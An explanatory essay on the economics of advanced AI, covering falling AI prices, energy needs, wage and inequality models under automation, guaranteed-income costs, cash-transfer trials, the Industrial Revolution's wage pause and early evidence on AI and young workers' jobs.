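Sam Altman expects both intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. The price of a given level of intelligence has already collapsed. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Stanford University's *AI Index* (2025) found that answers as good as those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. At that pace, the total fall in price might match, within a few more years, the fall in the price of light over most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

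But few customers want 2022's answers. They want new models to do harder work, and these models often reason at length, which uses many more tokens. People also have to check the results. If someone checks every attempt and the AI repeats the failures until one succeeds, the average cost of a finished task is

$$C = \frac{pn + h}{q}$$

where p is the price of a token, n is the number of tokens per attempt, h is the cost of checking an attempt and q is the chance that it succeeds. Suppose an attempt uses $2 of tokens and $10 of a person's time, and half of all attempts succeed. Each finished task then costs $24. Making the tokens free would lower that only to $20, while making the AI succeed every time would lower it to $12. At this stage, better AI would save the customer much more than cheaper AI.

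The programmers whom Demirer and colleagues studied seem to be in this position, since AI raised their output of code far more than their output of finished software.

Energy shows no sign of becoming free yet. American households spent 4.1% more on utilities in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while consumer prices rose 2.6%. Some of that increase may reflect heavier use, but electricity prices also rose faster than general inflation. The companies making AI cheaper are, for now, pushing up the price of other things people need. Memory chips mostly got cheaper for decades, until data centres bought so many in late 2025 that prices rose steeply. Manufacturers usually respond to such shortages by building factories, so this one is poor evidence about the 2040s.

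Intelligence could become cheap even if energy doesn't become free. People still pay for electricity, yet light costs them almost nothing because power is cheaper, wages are higher and bulbs are more efficient. AI could become cheap in the same way if chips and software keep improving. It is harder to argue that energy itself will become almost free, because power stations, cables and batteries all take materials and land. Robots could build them more cheaply, but somebody would have to build those robots first.

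### Could the planet support it, and does it need to?

Critics of economic growth doubt that the world could survive the abundance that AI optimists want. If output grew 10% a year for 30 years while the energy needed per dollar of output fell 2% a year, total energy use would still rise about 9.5 times. Energy per dollar would have to fall about 9% a year to keep total use steady.

Defenders of "green growth" expect technology to let output rise while environmental damage falls. In *A response to the World Inequality Lab*, the ecological economist Parrique accepts that several rich countries have managed this for carbon emissions. But he argues that it hasn't happened for most other kinds of environmental damage, that some of the successes vanish once one counts imported goods, and that emissions are falling far too slowly to meet climate targets. His evidence comes from a world without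 powerful AI, which might speed up the development of clean energy or put most growth into things like medicine and software. Raw energy is plentiful, since even 9.5 times today's use would be less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The difficulty is collecting it without using too much land and metal, and before the damage from fossil fuels becomes much worse.

Some of the same critics make a more radical claim, which is that the world already produces enough. Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, in *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, tested this by listing what a decent life requires and adding up the energy needed to supply it. Their list gives each person:

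- 2,000 to 2,150 calories of food a day
- 15 square metres of living space, in a home shared by four people and kept at around 20°C
- 50 litres of clean water a day, some of it hot
- 4 kilograms of new clothes a year
- 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel a year, depending on the country
- a phone from the age of ten, and a share of one laptop per household
- access to hospitals, and to school between the ages of 5 and 19

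The energy comes to 15.3 gigajoules a year per person, the same as running a 485-watt appliance all the time. For the whole world in 2050, it is 149 exajoules (149 billion gigajoules), over 60% less than people use now, despite a larger population. Under government policies already in place in 2019, sources other than fossil fuels were on course to supply about 130 exajoules by then.

The total depends on severe assumptions: every country uses the most efficient technology available, builders replace all the world's housing, and nobody gets much more than enough. When Millward-Hopkins and colleagues allowed larger homes, more meat, more flying and less advanced technology, the requirement rose to about 40 gigajoules per person, or just under 400 exajoules in all. They called even that version ambitious. They also acknowledged that adding up needs item by item tends to give too low a total,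 because it is easier to forget something than to count it twice.

Hickel and Sullivan's *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?* (2024) used later estimates and included raw materials as well. They found that providing decent living standards for 8.5 billion people would take 30% to 44% of the energy the world uses now and 29% to 42% of the materials. The low figures assume, among other things, that people eat vegetarian diets and that about half of all car travel moves to public transport. Raising everyone to Denmark's average income would require at least four times current world output. Hickel and Sullivan want governments to switch production from goods such as SUVs and mansions to housing, healthcare and other necessities. They estimate that at least 6.4 billion people lack some part of a decent living standard, so reaching it would greatly improve most people's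 lives.

An average says little about whether the poorest get enough. Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?*, allowed for inequality using the Gini coefficient G, which is 0 when everyone consumes the same amount and 1 when one person consumes everything. For the poorest tenth to reach a decent standard, average consumption has to exceed that standard by a factor that fits

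$$\frac{1+G}{1-G}$$

The factor is 1.5 when G is 0.2 and 3 when G is 0.5. The world uses about 2.5 times the energy and materials that decent lives would require if everyone had the same amount, but only about 1.5 times the requirement after this adjustment. The margin looks smaller for energy alone, with average use of 55 gigajoules per person against a requirement of 43.

Half of the countries studied fall short on energy. India uses 17 gigajoules per person. At its current level of inequality, it would need about 38, which it won't reach until after 2050 at the present rate. These figures are approximate because the energy data start from detailed estimates for a single year, 2011, and the materials target is the same for every country.

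In a published letter, Jeadran Malagón-Rojas objected to the study, reading it as a call for every country to use less energy. Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Whose descent?*, replied that they had not argued this, and that Peru and Colombia would need to double their energy use unless they became more equal. So even on this view, poor countries need a great deal of growth.

The politics are a bigger weakness. Parrique reports the economist Branko Milanovic's calculation that shrinking rich economies in this way would cut the incomes of 90% of their people. Parrique answers that a planned reduction would protect people in ways that a recession doesn't. He cites a simulation in which Sweden's economy shrinks by about 35% by 2050 while poverty and unemployment fall. The simulation includes a basic income, a global redistribution scheme and a 55% cut in working time, and no government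 is close to adopting such a package. Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues say their own model leaves out how to get there. If voters won't accept redistribution, growth from AI may be the easier way to help the poor, provided some of it reaches them.

These studies make a good case that post-scarcity in the weak sense is physically possible with existing technology. They measure energy and materials rather than working hours, so they don't show that it would take little labour to build the homes and nurse the patients. AI and robots could supply that labour, and they wouldn't need to multiply world output 17 times to meet basic needs. Post-scarcity in the strong sense has much less support. Light and tokens show that particular goods can become almost free, but the household budget suggests that a quarter to a half of what people now buy would still cost money, and people would have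 more to spend competing for the best of it.

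## How the gains could reach people who no longer earn wages

Cheaper goods only help people who have money to spend, and most people get theirs by working. Workers received 58% of American business income in 2023, by Jones and Tonetti's measure. If machines come to do the same jobs, a family's buying power will depend on what its labour is still worth, what it owns, and what the government or anyone else gives it.

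### What labour is worth when a machine can do the job

A firm won't pay a worker more than it would cost to get the job done another way. If a machine can do a bookkeeper's work for $5 an hour, no bookkeeper can charge much more than $5. The wage doesn't fall to zero, though, because the machine uses chips and electricity that could be used for something else. A bookkeeper who does the accounts makes them available for that other use.

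Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a model of a whole economy around this idea. Once AI can do all work and computing power is plentiful, the wage for a given skill settles at

$$W = A \times c$$

where c is the computing power needed to replicate the hardest thing the worker does, and A is what one unit of computing power adds to output. People may keep some jobs that the economy could grow without, such as hospitality and live performance. Their pay is still capped, because firms would automate the work if it cost more than the machine.

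Labour's share of income can fall towards zero without wages falling. Suppose all the world's workers can do as much work as 100 units of computing power, and the world has 100 units. Workers then earn half of all income. If computing power grows to 9,900 units, workers earn 1% of all income, although each is still paid the same.

Labour's share of income could take decades to fall to 1%. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹. On the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. Computing capacity would have to grow about eight million-fold to bring labour's share down to 1%. It grew roughly a thousandfold between 2007 and the early 2020s, and at that pace the growth needed would take nearly 40 years. But companies are now adding AI chips much faster than that, and an AI may need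 less computing than a brain to do the same job.

Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and went on producing as before, they would earn their old wages. A competitive economy therefore has to pay them at least as much to work outside the zone. Individual workers can still lose, especially those who used to earn high pay for rare skills.

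### When wages collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is less reassuring. Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, machines take over tasks in order from the simplest to the most complex, while people save and build more machines. Automating a task makes the economy more productive, which raises demand for the tasks that still need people, but it also leaves the workers who did that task looking for other work.

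If investment adds new machines fast enough to keep pace with automation, labour stays scarce and wages grow. If automation outpaces investment, the tasks that still need people can't employy every worker, and some have to compete directly with machines. Everyone's wage then falls to the cost of using a machine in place of a worker, even for tasks that only people can do.

With the settings Korinek and Suh use, wages grow at twice the rate at which machines take over the remaining tasks, as long as machines take over no more than 9% of them a year. Wage growth peaks at that limit, at 18% a year. If machines take over 15% of the remaining tasks a year, wages grow only 6%, and if they take over more than 18%, wages collapse and stay flat. So the same technology can be very good or very bad for workers depending on how fast it arrives.

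| Scenario | How fast machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grow about 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail that only people can do | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

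In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows 18% a year. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, wages settle about 64% below their initial level.

Restrepo's result is better for workers mainly because he assumes they can produce things using only labor. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers also use machines, which can earn more elsewhere once AI arrives. Land raises the same problem. A farmer in the zone without AI would have to outbid solar farms and robot factories for a field. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if workers need land, but he expects the damage to be limited because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, though a worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

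The shortage may have a large effect on wages. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns 10% of income, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Better technology could have the opposite effect. If AI does research too, wages eventually start rising quickly in their simulation. Restrepo's equations also imply rising wages, because each discovery makes both people and machines more productive. Korinek and Suh think both forces will probably operate, but they have no model that combines them. Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether full automation would raise or lower the average wage.

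Governments could protect wages by slowing automation. In Korinek and Suh's example, a planner who wants wages to grow as fast as possible starts restricting automation in year 14 of the baseline AGI scenario, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The restrictions reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have. A few restrictions might arise anyway if people insist on human judges and priests.

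### Who would own the machines

A collapse in wages would matter much less if everyone owned plenty of capital. Korinek and Suh's model assumes they do, since a single household represents everyone and owns all the machines. That household gets far richer as its wage collapses.

In reality, ownership is very unequal. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives figures for the United States. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the bottom half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their homes, and a cheap house doesn't help make chips or robots.

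The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality keeps growing unless governments redistribute or a disaster such as a war intervenes. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because as the rich accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less and workers became more valuable. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit on inequality, and almost all income would go to whoever owned them.

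The Gini coefficient, which rises from 0 to 1 as inequality grows, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel think it would go higher, perhaps to 0.95, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

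Differences in saving would then widen the gap. If two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20% a year, and one reinvests 90% of its income while the other reinvests half, after 30 years the first is eight times as rich as the second. The rich also have access to better investments. Private companies, which most small investors can't buy into, now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

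Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes the essay's claims that labour's share will go to zero and that a progressive global tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson objects that an all-powerful AI is incompatible with stable property law. He also points out that people found new work when farming stopped employing most of them.

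The farming example is weak here, because displaced farmworkers moved to jobs that machines couldn't do, and Trammell and Patel assume that no such jobs remain. Thompson's point about property is harder to answer. A share certificate has value only if whoever controls the robots honours it. One reader commented under the essay that AI systems would probably end up owning the capital, because they would have better information than any human investor.

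Whether people still suffer scarcity, though, depends less on inequality than on what the poorest can afford. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that wages might be very high in absolute terms after full automation. People would be destitute if their wages fell, they owned nothing, and nobody shared the gains with them.

### What a guaranteed income would cost

Suppose a government pays everyone a floor of F dollars a year. The share of national income it needs is

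$$\frac{F}{\bar{y}}$$

where ȳ is average income per person. A floor of $12,000 in a country with an average of $75,000 takes 16%. If average income grows tenfold and the floor stays the same, it takes 1.6%. Elon Musk hasn't said how much "universal high income" would be, but a payment equal to today's average is one reasonable reading.

| Average income compared with now | Years needed at 3.5% growth | Years needed at 10% growth | Cost of a $12,000 floor | Cost of a $75,000 floor |
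|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 0 | 16% | 100% |
| 2.8 times | 30 | 11 | 5.7% | 36% |
| 10 times | 67 | 24 | 1.6% | 10% |

A rich country could afford a basic floor without an AI boom, if voters were willing to pay for it. Musk's version would first need an enormous rise in output. These are gross costs, and the net cost would be lower because many people would pay about as much in taxes as they received.

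The formula assumes that prices don't change. If a third of the $12,000 goes on housing and rents rise in line with average income, the payment would have to rise to $48,000 after tenfold growth. That would still take only 6.4% of income, but freezing the payment at $12,000 could leave people homeless.

The end of wages would also change the tax base. If a government taxed only income from capital, which is now about 42% of business income, it would need a rate of 38% to fund the $12,000 floor. If all income came from capital, a rate of 16% would be enough. But investors can move capital to countries with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel calculate that when investments return 5% a year, an investor who sends all new money to a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the high-tax one. If returns were 100%, it would take a year. Robot factories also wouldn't need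 to be near skilled workers, so countries might undercut one another until little tax on capital was left. Trammell and Patel therefore want governments to agree on a tax together.

Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, but Trammell and Patel estimate that land and other natural resources provide no more than about 5% of total income, too little to limit inequality. That money could do more to prevent want. Once average income passed $240,000, a little over three times today's level, 5% would cover a $12,000 income floor for everyone. That is the most the tax could fund at that income, since the government would have to tax away all the rent and find other money for everything else it does. Still, this suggests that ending want requires far less international agreement than keeping incomes roughly equal.

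### Ways of sharing the money

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), written for the DeepMind Institute, evaluates eleven policies on whether they would give people agency and democratic power, protect their welfare, be feasible to introduce, and keep working however AI develops. These criteria conflict. For example, government payments protect people's welfare but leave them dependent on the next government, while a personal stake in companies gives them more independence but also more risk.

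*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper, assesses 24 measures and recommends building on a negative income tax, alongside targeted industrial policy. Under such a tax, the government tops up low incomes and gradually reduces the payments as people earn more. If the guarantee is $12,000 and falls by 40 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 receives another $8,000, and payments stop once earnings reach $30,000. The scheme would cost little while most people had jobs, and would automatically become a basic income if wages disappeared. That makes it a sensible first step when nobody knows how much work AI will take over. However, the paper's ratings come from an automated system of several agents, so they are closer to structured opinion than to evidence.

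A universal basic income is simpler than a negative income tax, and nobody loses any of it by taking a job. But the government has to raise the full gross cost from the start.

OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, which would invest on the public's behalf and share the returns. If the fund earned 4% a year and paid out all its earnings, it would need $300,000 per person to pay everyone $12,000 a year. For the United States, that is about $100 trillion, more than three times the country's annual output. With a 20% return, the fund would need $60,000 per person. It would do best if it bought shares before an AI boom, but taxpayers would lose money if the boom never came. Owning shares would also give the government a reason to protect the profits of the companies it invested in.

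Another approach is to give people capital. Korinek lists "universal basic capital" beside basic income as a form of social insurance that doesn't depend on work. People could leave this capital to their children, and a later government would find it harder to take away. But they could also sell it and spend the proceeds, so Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend the assets they live on. Sam Altman has floated "universal basic compute", which the Berggruen Institute describes as a share of a powerful AI's capacity that people could use, sell or donate. If the price of AI keeps falling sharply, that share might soon be worth very little.

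Trammell and Ho, in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, treat how to raise the money as a separate question. OpenAI wants governments to rely less on taxing pay and more on taxing profits and capital gains, and suggests a tax on automated labour, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for 'tax on automated labour'*. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would begin with taxes on consumption. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the proceeds shared equally, wouldn't discourage saving. But it would raise too little if AI systems came to use most of the economy's resources, since no person would be consuming them. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital at perhaps 4% a year, depending on how much people prefer income now to income later. A higher rate would give people more at once but leave less capital to grow.

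In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a surcharge on each use of an AI model, which the government of the customer's country would collect. Even a country with no data centres could then raise money from AI. *Rethinking taxation for the age of AI* objects that the profits may go to others, such as companies that hold valuable data. In that case the tax would fall on businesses that aren't making much from AI.

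Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* favours expanded unemployment insurance if AI causes a moderate rise in unemployment. For mass unemployment, it mentions basic income, public funds and shared equity, but Anthropic says it is less certain about these options.

### What cash trials have found

The charity GiveDirectly is running the largest trial of basic income, in rural Kenya. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compares 195 villages where adults received money with 100 where they didn't. In some villages, each adult was to get about 75 cents a day for 12 years. In others, adults got the same amount for two years, or about $500 at once. After roughly two years, people who received money weren't working less overall, though many had left paid jobs to work for themselves. The lump sum and the 12-year promise led people to start more businesses than the two-year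 payments did, probably because people who expect money for years can take risks or save up together.

In the United States, the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Altman helped to fund it. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payments reduced the share of people working or looking for work by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's. A companion paper, *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), found that stress and mental health improved in the first year, but these gains had disappeared by the second.

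These are good experiments, and they make it hard to believe that people given cash simply stop working. But small trials can't show what would happen if a whole country gave out cash. The money came from outside, so nobody nearby paid higher taxes for it. A thousand recipients spread across two states are too few to push up rents. The participants also knew that the payments would end and that they would need a job afterwards.

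*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to testing a whole economy. It followed GiveDirectly payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 households across 653 Kenyan villages. The payments equalled about 15% of local output in the peak year. Each dollar raised local output by about $2.50, neighbours who received nothing also gained, and prices rose by only around 0.1%. But donors abroad supplied the money, and local shops and workshops had spare capacity. The supply of homes in a popular city wouldn't grow as easily in response to extra spending.

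Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from an investment fund built with oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no drop in total employment, though more people worked part-time. A universal payment can therefore last for decades, but Alaska's is only about a tenth of the floor above.

Most of this research is about whether payments make people work less. The risk that they do is an important objection to basic income now, but it would matter much less if machines did the work. The more important question would then be whether voters and rulers kept paying people whose labour they no longer needed, which trials cannot test.

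### The people with the least

The World Bank estimated in June 2025 that about 808 million people, or one in ten, were living on less than $3 a day, in 2021 prices and adjusted for what money buys in each country. The United Nations' *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World* (2025) put the number of hungry people at about 673 million in 2024, including more than a fifth of Africa's population.

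Even if the 808 million people in extreme poverty had no income, lifting them out of it by giving each $3 a day would cost about $885 billion a year, less than half of 1% of what the world produces on the same measure. The actual shortfall is much smaller because most of them have some income. But governments don't know exactly how poor each family is, so they have to pay many people more than they need.

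*What Would It Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries that are home to half the world's poor, and an older poverty line of $2.15 a day. It estimates that reducing poverty in those countries from 12% to 1% through targeted payments would cost about $170 billion a year, 5.5 times the amount by which people's incomes fall short of the line. Paying everyone there a basic income would cost about five times as much as the targeted payments. Extending the targeted payments to the whole world would take an estimated 0.3% or so of global output.

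Rich countries gave about $212 billion in official aid in 2024, and several were cutting their aid. Much of that money goes to things other than payments to poor people, including health programmes, war relief and housing refugees in the donor countries. Many of the poorest people live where wars or weak governments make payments hard to deliver. But the main obstacle is that the money needed belongs to people in other countries, who have chosen not to send it.

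The world can already afford to end extreme poverty and hasn't done so, which suggests that abundance alone won't ensure the gains are shared. Tenfold growth would cut the cost of ending extreme poverty to about 0.03% of output, and people may be more generous when giving costs them almost nothing. But they may also get used to being richer, as they have before, and be no more generous than they are now.

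Poor countries can't easily fund these payments alone. Paying everyone in sub-Saharan Africa Kenya's 75 cents a day would cost about 14% of the region's output, which averages $2,000 a head. That is nearly as much as many African governments raise in tax. In the United States, the same payment would cost under 0.4% of output. Korinek therefore thinks the problem of sharing AI's gains is most severe between countries.

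### Could poor countries grow 20% a year?

Amodei describes growth of 20% a year in the developing world as a "dream scenario" and perhaps a goal. Half would come from AI helping people make better economic decisions and half from the spread of technologies that AI had helped develop faster. At that rate, output per person in sub-Saharan Africa would reach today's American level in about 23 years if the region's population kept growing about 2.5% a year.

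No large country has grown nearly this fast for long. In 2008 the Commission on Growth and Development, a panel of economists and policymakers, found only 13 economies that had grown by 7% a year or more for at least 25 years since 1950. China, the most impressive, averaged a little under 10% for three decades. Guyana has averaged well over 20% since it began pumping oil in 2019, but it has fewer than a million people and foreign companies brought in most of the equipment. Amodei is asking for twice China's growth rate across more than a hundred countries, including some at war.

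Poor countries' catch-up with rich ones hasn't been automatic either. Trammell and Patel write that poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years. But Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, found no such pattern between the 1960s and the 1980s, and clear catch-up only since 2000.

AI might also remove the usual reason poor countries catch up with rich ones. Countries such as South Korea grew by importing machines and methods that made low-paid, underused workers much more productive. If robots can do the work, a company has less reason to build a factory where wages are low. Trammell and Patel expect countries' incomes to stay roughly in proportion to the capital they start with. Countries with natural resources are a partial exception, but foreigners own many of those resources, including about half of South Africa's.

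Before automation is complete, AI could help poor countries a great deal. Patients at a clinic without a doctor and farmers without an adviser have more to gain from cheap expertise than most people in rich countries do. Poor countries can also copy what others have invented. Amodei doesn't assume that growth will spread unaided. *What Happens to Developing Countries in an AI-Driven World*, a summary of Patel's interview with him, lists data centres in Africa, an AI-driven drug industry and philanthropy from newly rich people among his suggestions. Data centres employ few people, however, so they would do little for the local poor unless the government taxed them or local people owned a share.

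Ending want doesn't require 20% growth. At 7% a year, with the same population growth, average output per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from $2,000 to about $7,300 in 30 years. A $12,000 floor would still be unaffordable, but a payment of 75 cents a day, like Kenya's, would cost under 4% of output instead of 14%.

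## What happens to people who live through the change

When an economy grows 10% a year, average income takes 24 years to rise tenfold. A bookkeeper who loses her job at 45, at the start of that period, will be 69 when it ends. She needs an income in the meantime, and jobs can vanish much faster than governments set up new payments, people learn new trades or new firms start hiring. A country can therefore end up rich even though the change ruined many of the people who lived through it. The main historical test of this is Britain's Industrial Revolution.

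### The Engels' pause

The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) found in *Engels’ pause* that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose only 12%. If wages had kept up with output, they would have been about 30% higher in 1840. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as that period was ending.

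The worst part came between 1800 and 1830, when the famous inventions were spreading. Output per worker grew 0.63% a year, but real wages didn't grow. That period is as long as the generation in the last-generation claim, and someone who started work in 1800 could have spent most of a working life without a rise in real wages.

The gains went to owners of capital, whose share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth. The yearly return on capital rose from near 10% to above 20%. Allen attributes this to a shortage of capital, since the new technology required a great deal of it, including houses for people moving to the towns. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, and by mid-century this had built enough capital for wages to rise with output.

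Allen fitted his model using only the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it still roughly matched the timing of changes in between. That counts in its favour, but other historians blame the Napoleonic Wars, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which kept bread expensive until 1846. A good fit to one country's history can't rule out these explanations.

If Allen is right, the pause in British wage growth ended because new factories and railways still needed workers, so more capital increased demand for them. If everything were automated, more capital would no longer have that effect, so the recovery in British wages is better evidence about partial automation than about full automation.

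Gregory Clark, another economic historian, denies that workers fell behind at all. He thinks real wages grew faster than in Charles Feinstein's series, which Allen uses, and that output grew more slowly. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. One reason to be cautious about Clark's later wage series is that it relies on building workers, whose work had hardly been mechanized. Even if Clark is right about the average, some workers did terribly.

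The best-known example is the cotton handloom weavers. Machines helped them at first by making yarn cheaper, and around 1805 a weaver could earn more than 20 shillings a week. By the early 1830s, the usual estimate is that this had fallen to about 6 shillings, while food prices had fallen much less. Power looms were only part of the reason. Most of the fall in earnings came before 1820, when Britain had around 14,000 power looms and some 240,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers kept joining the trade, and Parliament had rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808. Power looms then replaced most of the handloom weavers, and only about 40,000 were left by 1850. Many older weavers never left the trade, while their children went to work in the factories.

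Health suffered as well. Life expectancy in England stayed at around 40 from the 1820s until about 1870. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in the large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, and didn't clearly pass its old level until the 1870s. The main causes were crowding and filthy water, which AI is unlikely to bring back. The risk to health now comes mostly from losing a job.

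### What losing a job costs

Economists have followed workers for decades after mass layoffs, which they favour studying because a firm that closes a whole plant isn't picking out its worst employees. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1980s. Six years later, these workers still earned about 25% less than if they had kept those jobs. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter later added up the losses over 20 years for American men. Those laid off when unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings, compared with 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8%.

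Some laid-off workers died sooner. Sullivan and von Wachter found that death rates among long-tenured male workers in Pennsylvania rose by 50% to 100% in the year after a layoff and stayed 10% to 15% higher for the next 20 years. For a man who lost his job at 40, that would mean living a year to a year and a half less.

The "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports into the United States from the 1990s, did similar damage to whole towns. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared places whose industries faced heavy Chinese competition with places whose industries faced little. The surge levelled off around 2010, but employment in the worst-hit places was still depressed in 2019. A common estimate is that the surge eliminated 2 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is only about 200,000 a year in a workforce of roughly 150 million, but a loss that is small nationally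 can do lasting harm when it falls on a few places. Autor and colleagues later found that many of these places did add jobs after 2010, but these went largely to young people, women and immigrants, and mostly not to the former factory workers.

Early figures on AI look like a milder version of this. Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) describes an analysis by the bank Goldman Sachs of more than 15,000 laid-off Americans. Since 2025, those from jobs exposed to AI have taken about a month longer than others to find work and have been about 10 percentage points more likely to be jobless a year later. Workers over 35 had the longest delays. But the official survey doesn't record whether AI caused a layoff, so Goldman guessed from the worker's occupation, how widely the industry used AI, and whether the employer had abolished the post.

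The same article gives an official figure that is worrying whatever the cause. Among long-serving workers who lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025 and found full-time work again, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

Most of the debate is about young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates a study known as "Canaries in the Coal Mine", which uses records from the payroll company ADP. In June 2026, employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was about 19% below the level it would have reached had it kept pace with less exposed jobs, up from 15% a year earlier. Employment in this age group fell about 11% in the exposed jobs after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and grew about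 10% in the others. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer beginners, rather than because they laid people off. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The declines are mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and they remain after leaving out technology firms and adjusting for remote work. But the gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

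*You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds something similar in official employment records. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed industries and states. The paper also finds that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out. That timing slightly weakens the AI explanation, since hardly any firm could have reorganised its work around a chatbot by early 2023. The Harvard economist David Deming dates the start of the decline even earlier, about six months before ChatGPT, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

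Deming suspects remote work, and *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) makes the most detailed case for that, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Beginners are harder to supervise and train from a distance, so firms that work remotely have a reason to prefer experienced people. But the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with, so the effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate. The rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical.

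High exposure to either AI or remote work, considered on its own, predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are juniors. When Lambert and Schindler account for both together, the remote-work effect remains but the AI effect shrinks, often to a level they can't distinguish from zero. They don't claim that AI has had no effect on jobs, and their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, before the most capable agents had spread. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that both may have contributed, because remote work split junior jobs into routine pieces that AI could then take over.

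*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses a natural experiment to avoid the problem. Large firms that store their code on GitHub review their contracts on a fixed schedule, and they can buy GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, much more easily during a review than at other times. The firms had set these schedules before Copilot existed, so the timing of a firm's review had nothing to do with its hiring plans. A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

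At the firms that adopted because of the review, technical hiring fell 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell roughly 40%, and hiring of experienced ones didn't change. Firms didn't lay off more people, and the lost hires came to less than 0.2% of an average workforce of 8,000.

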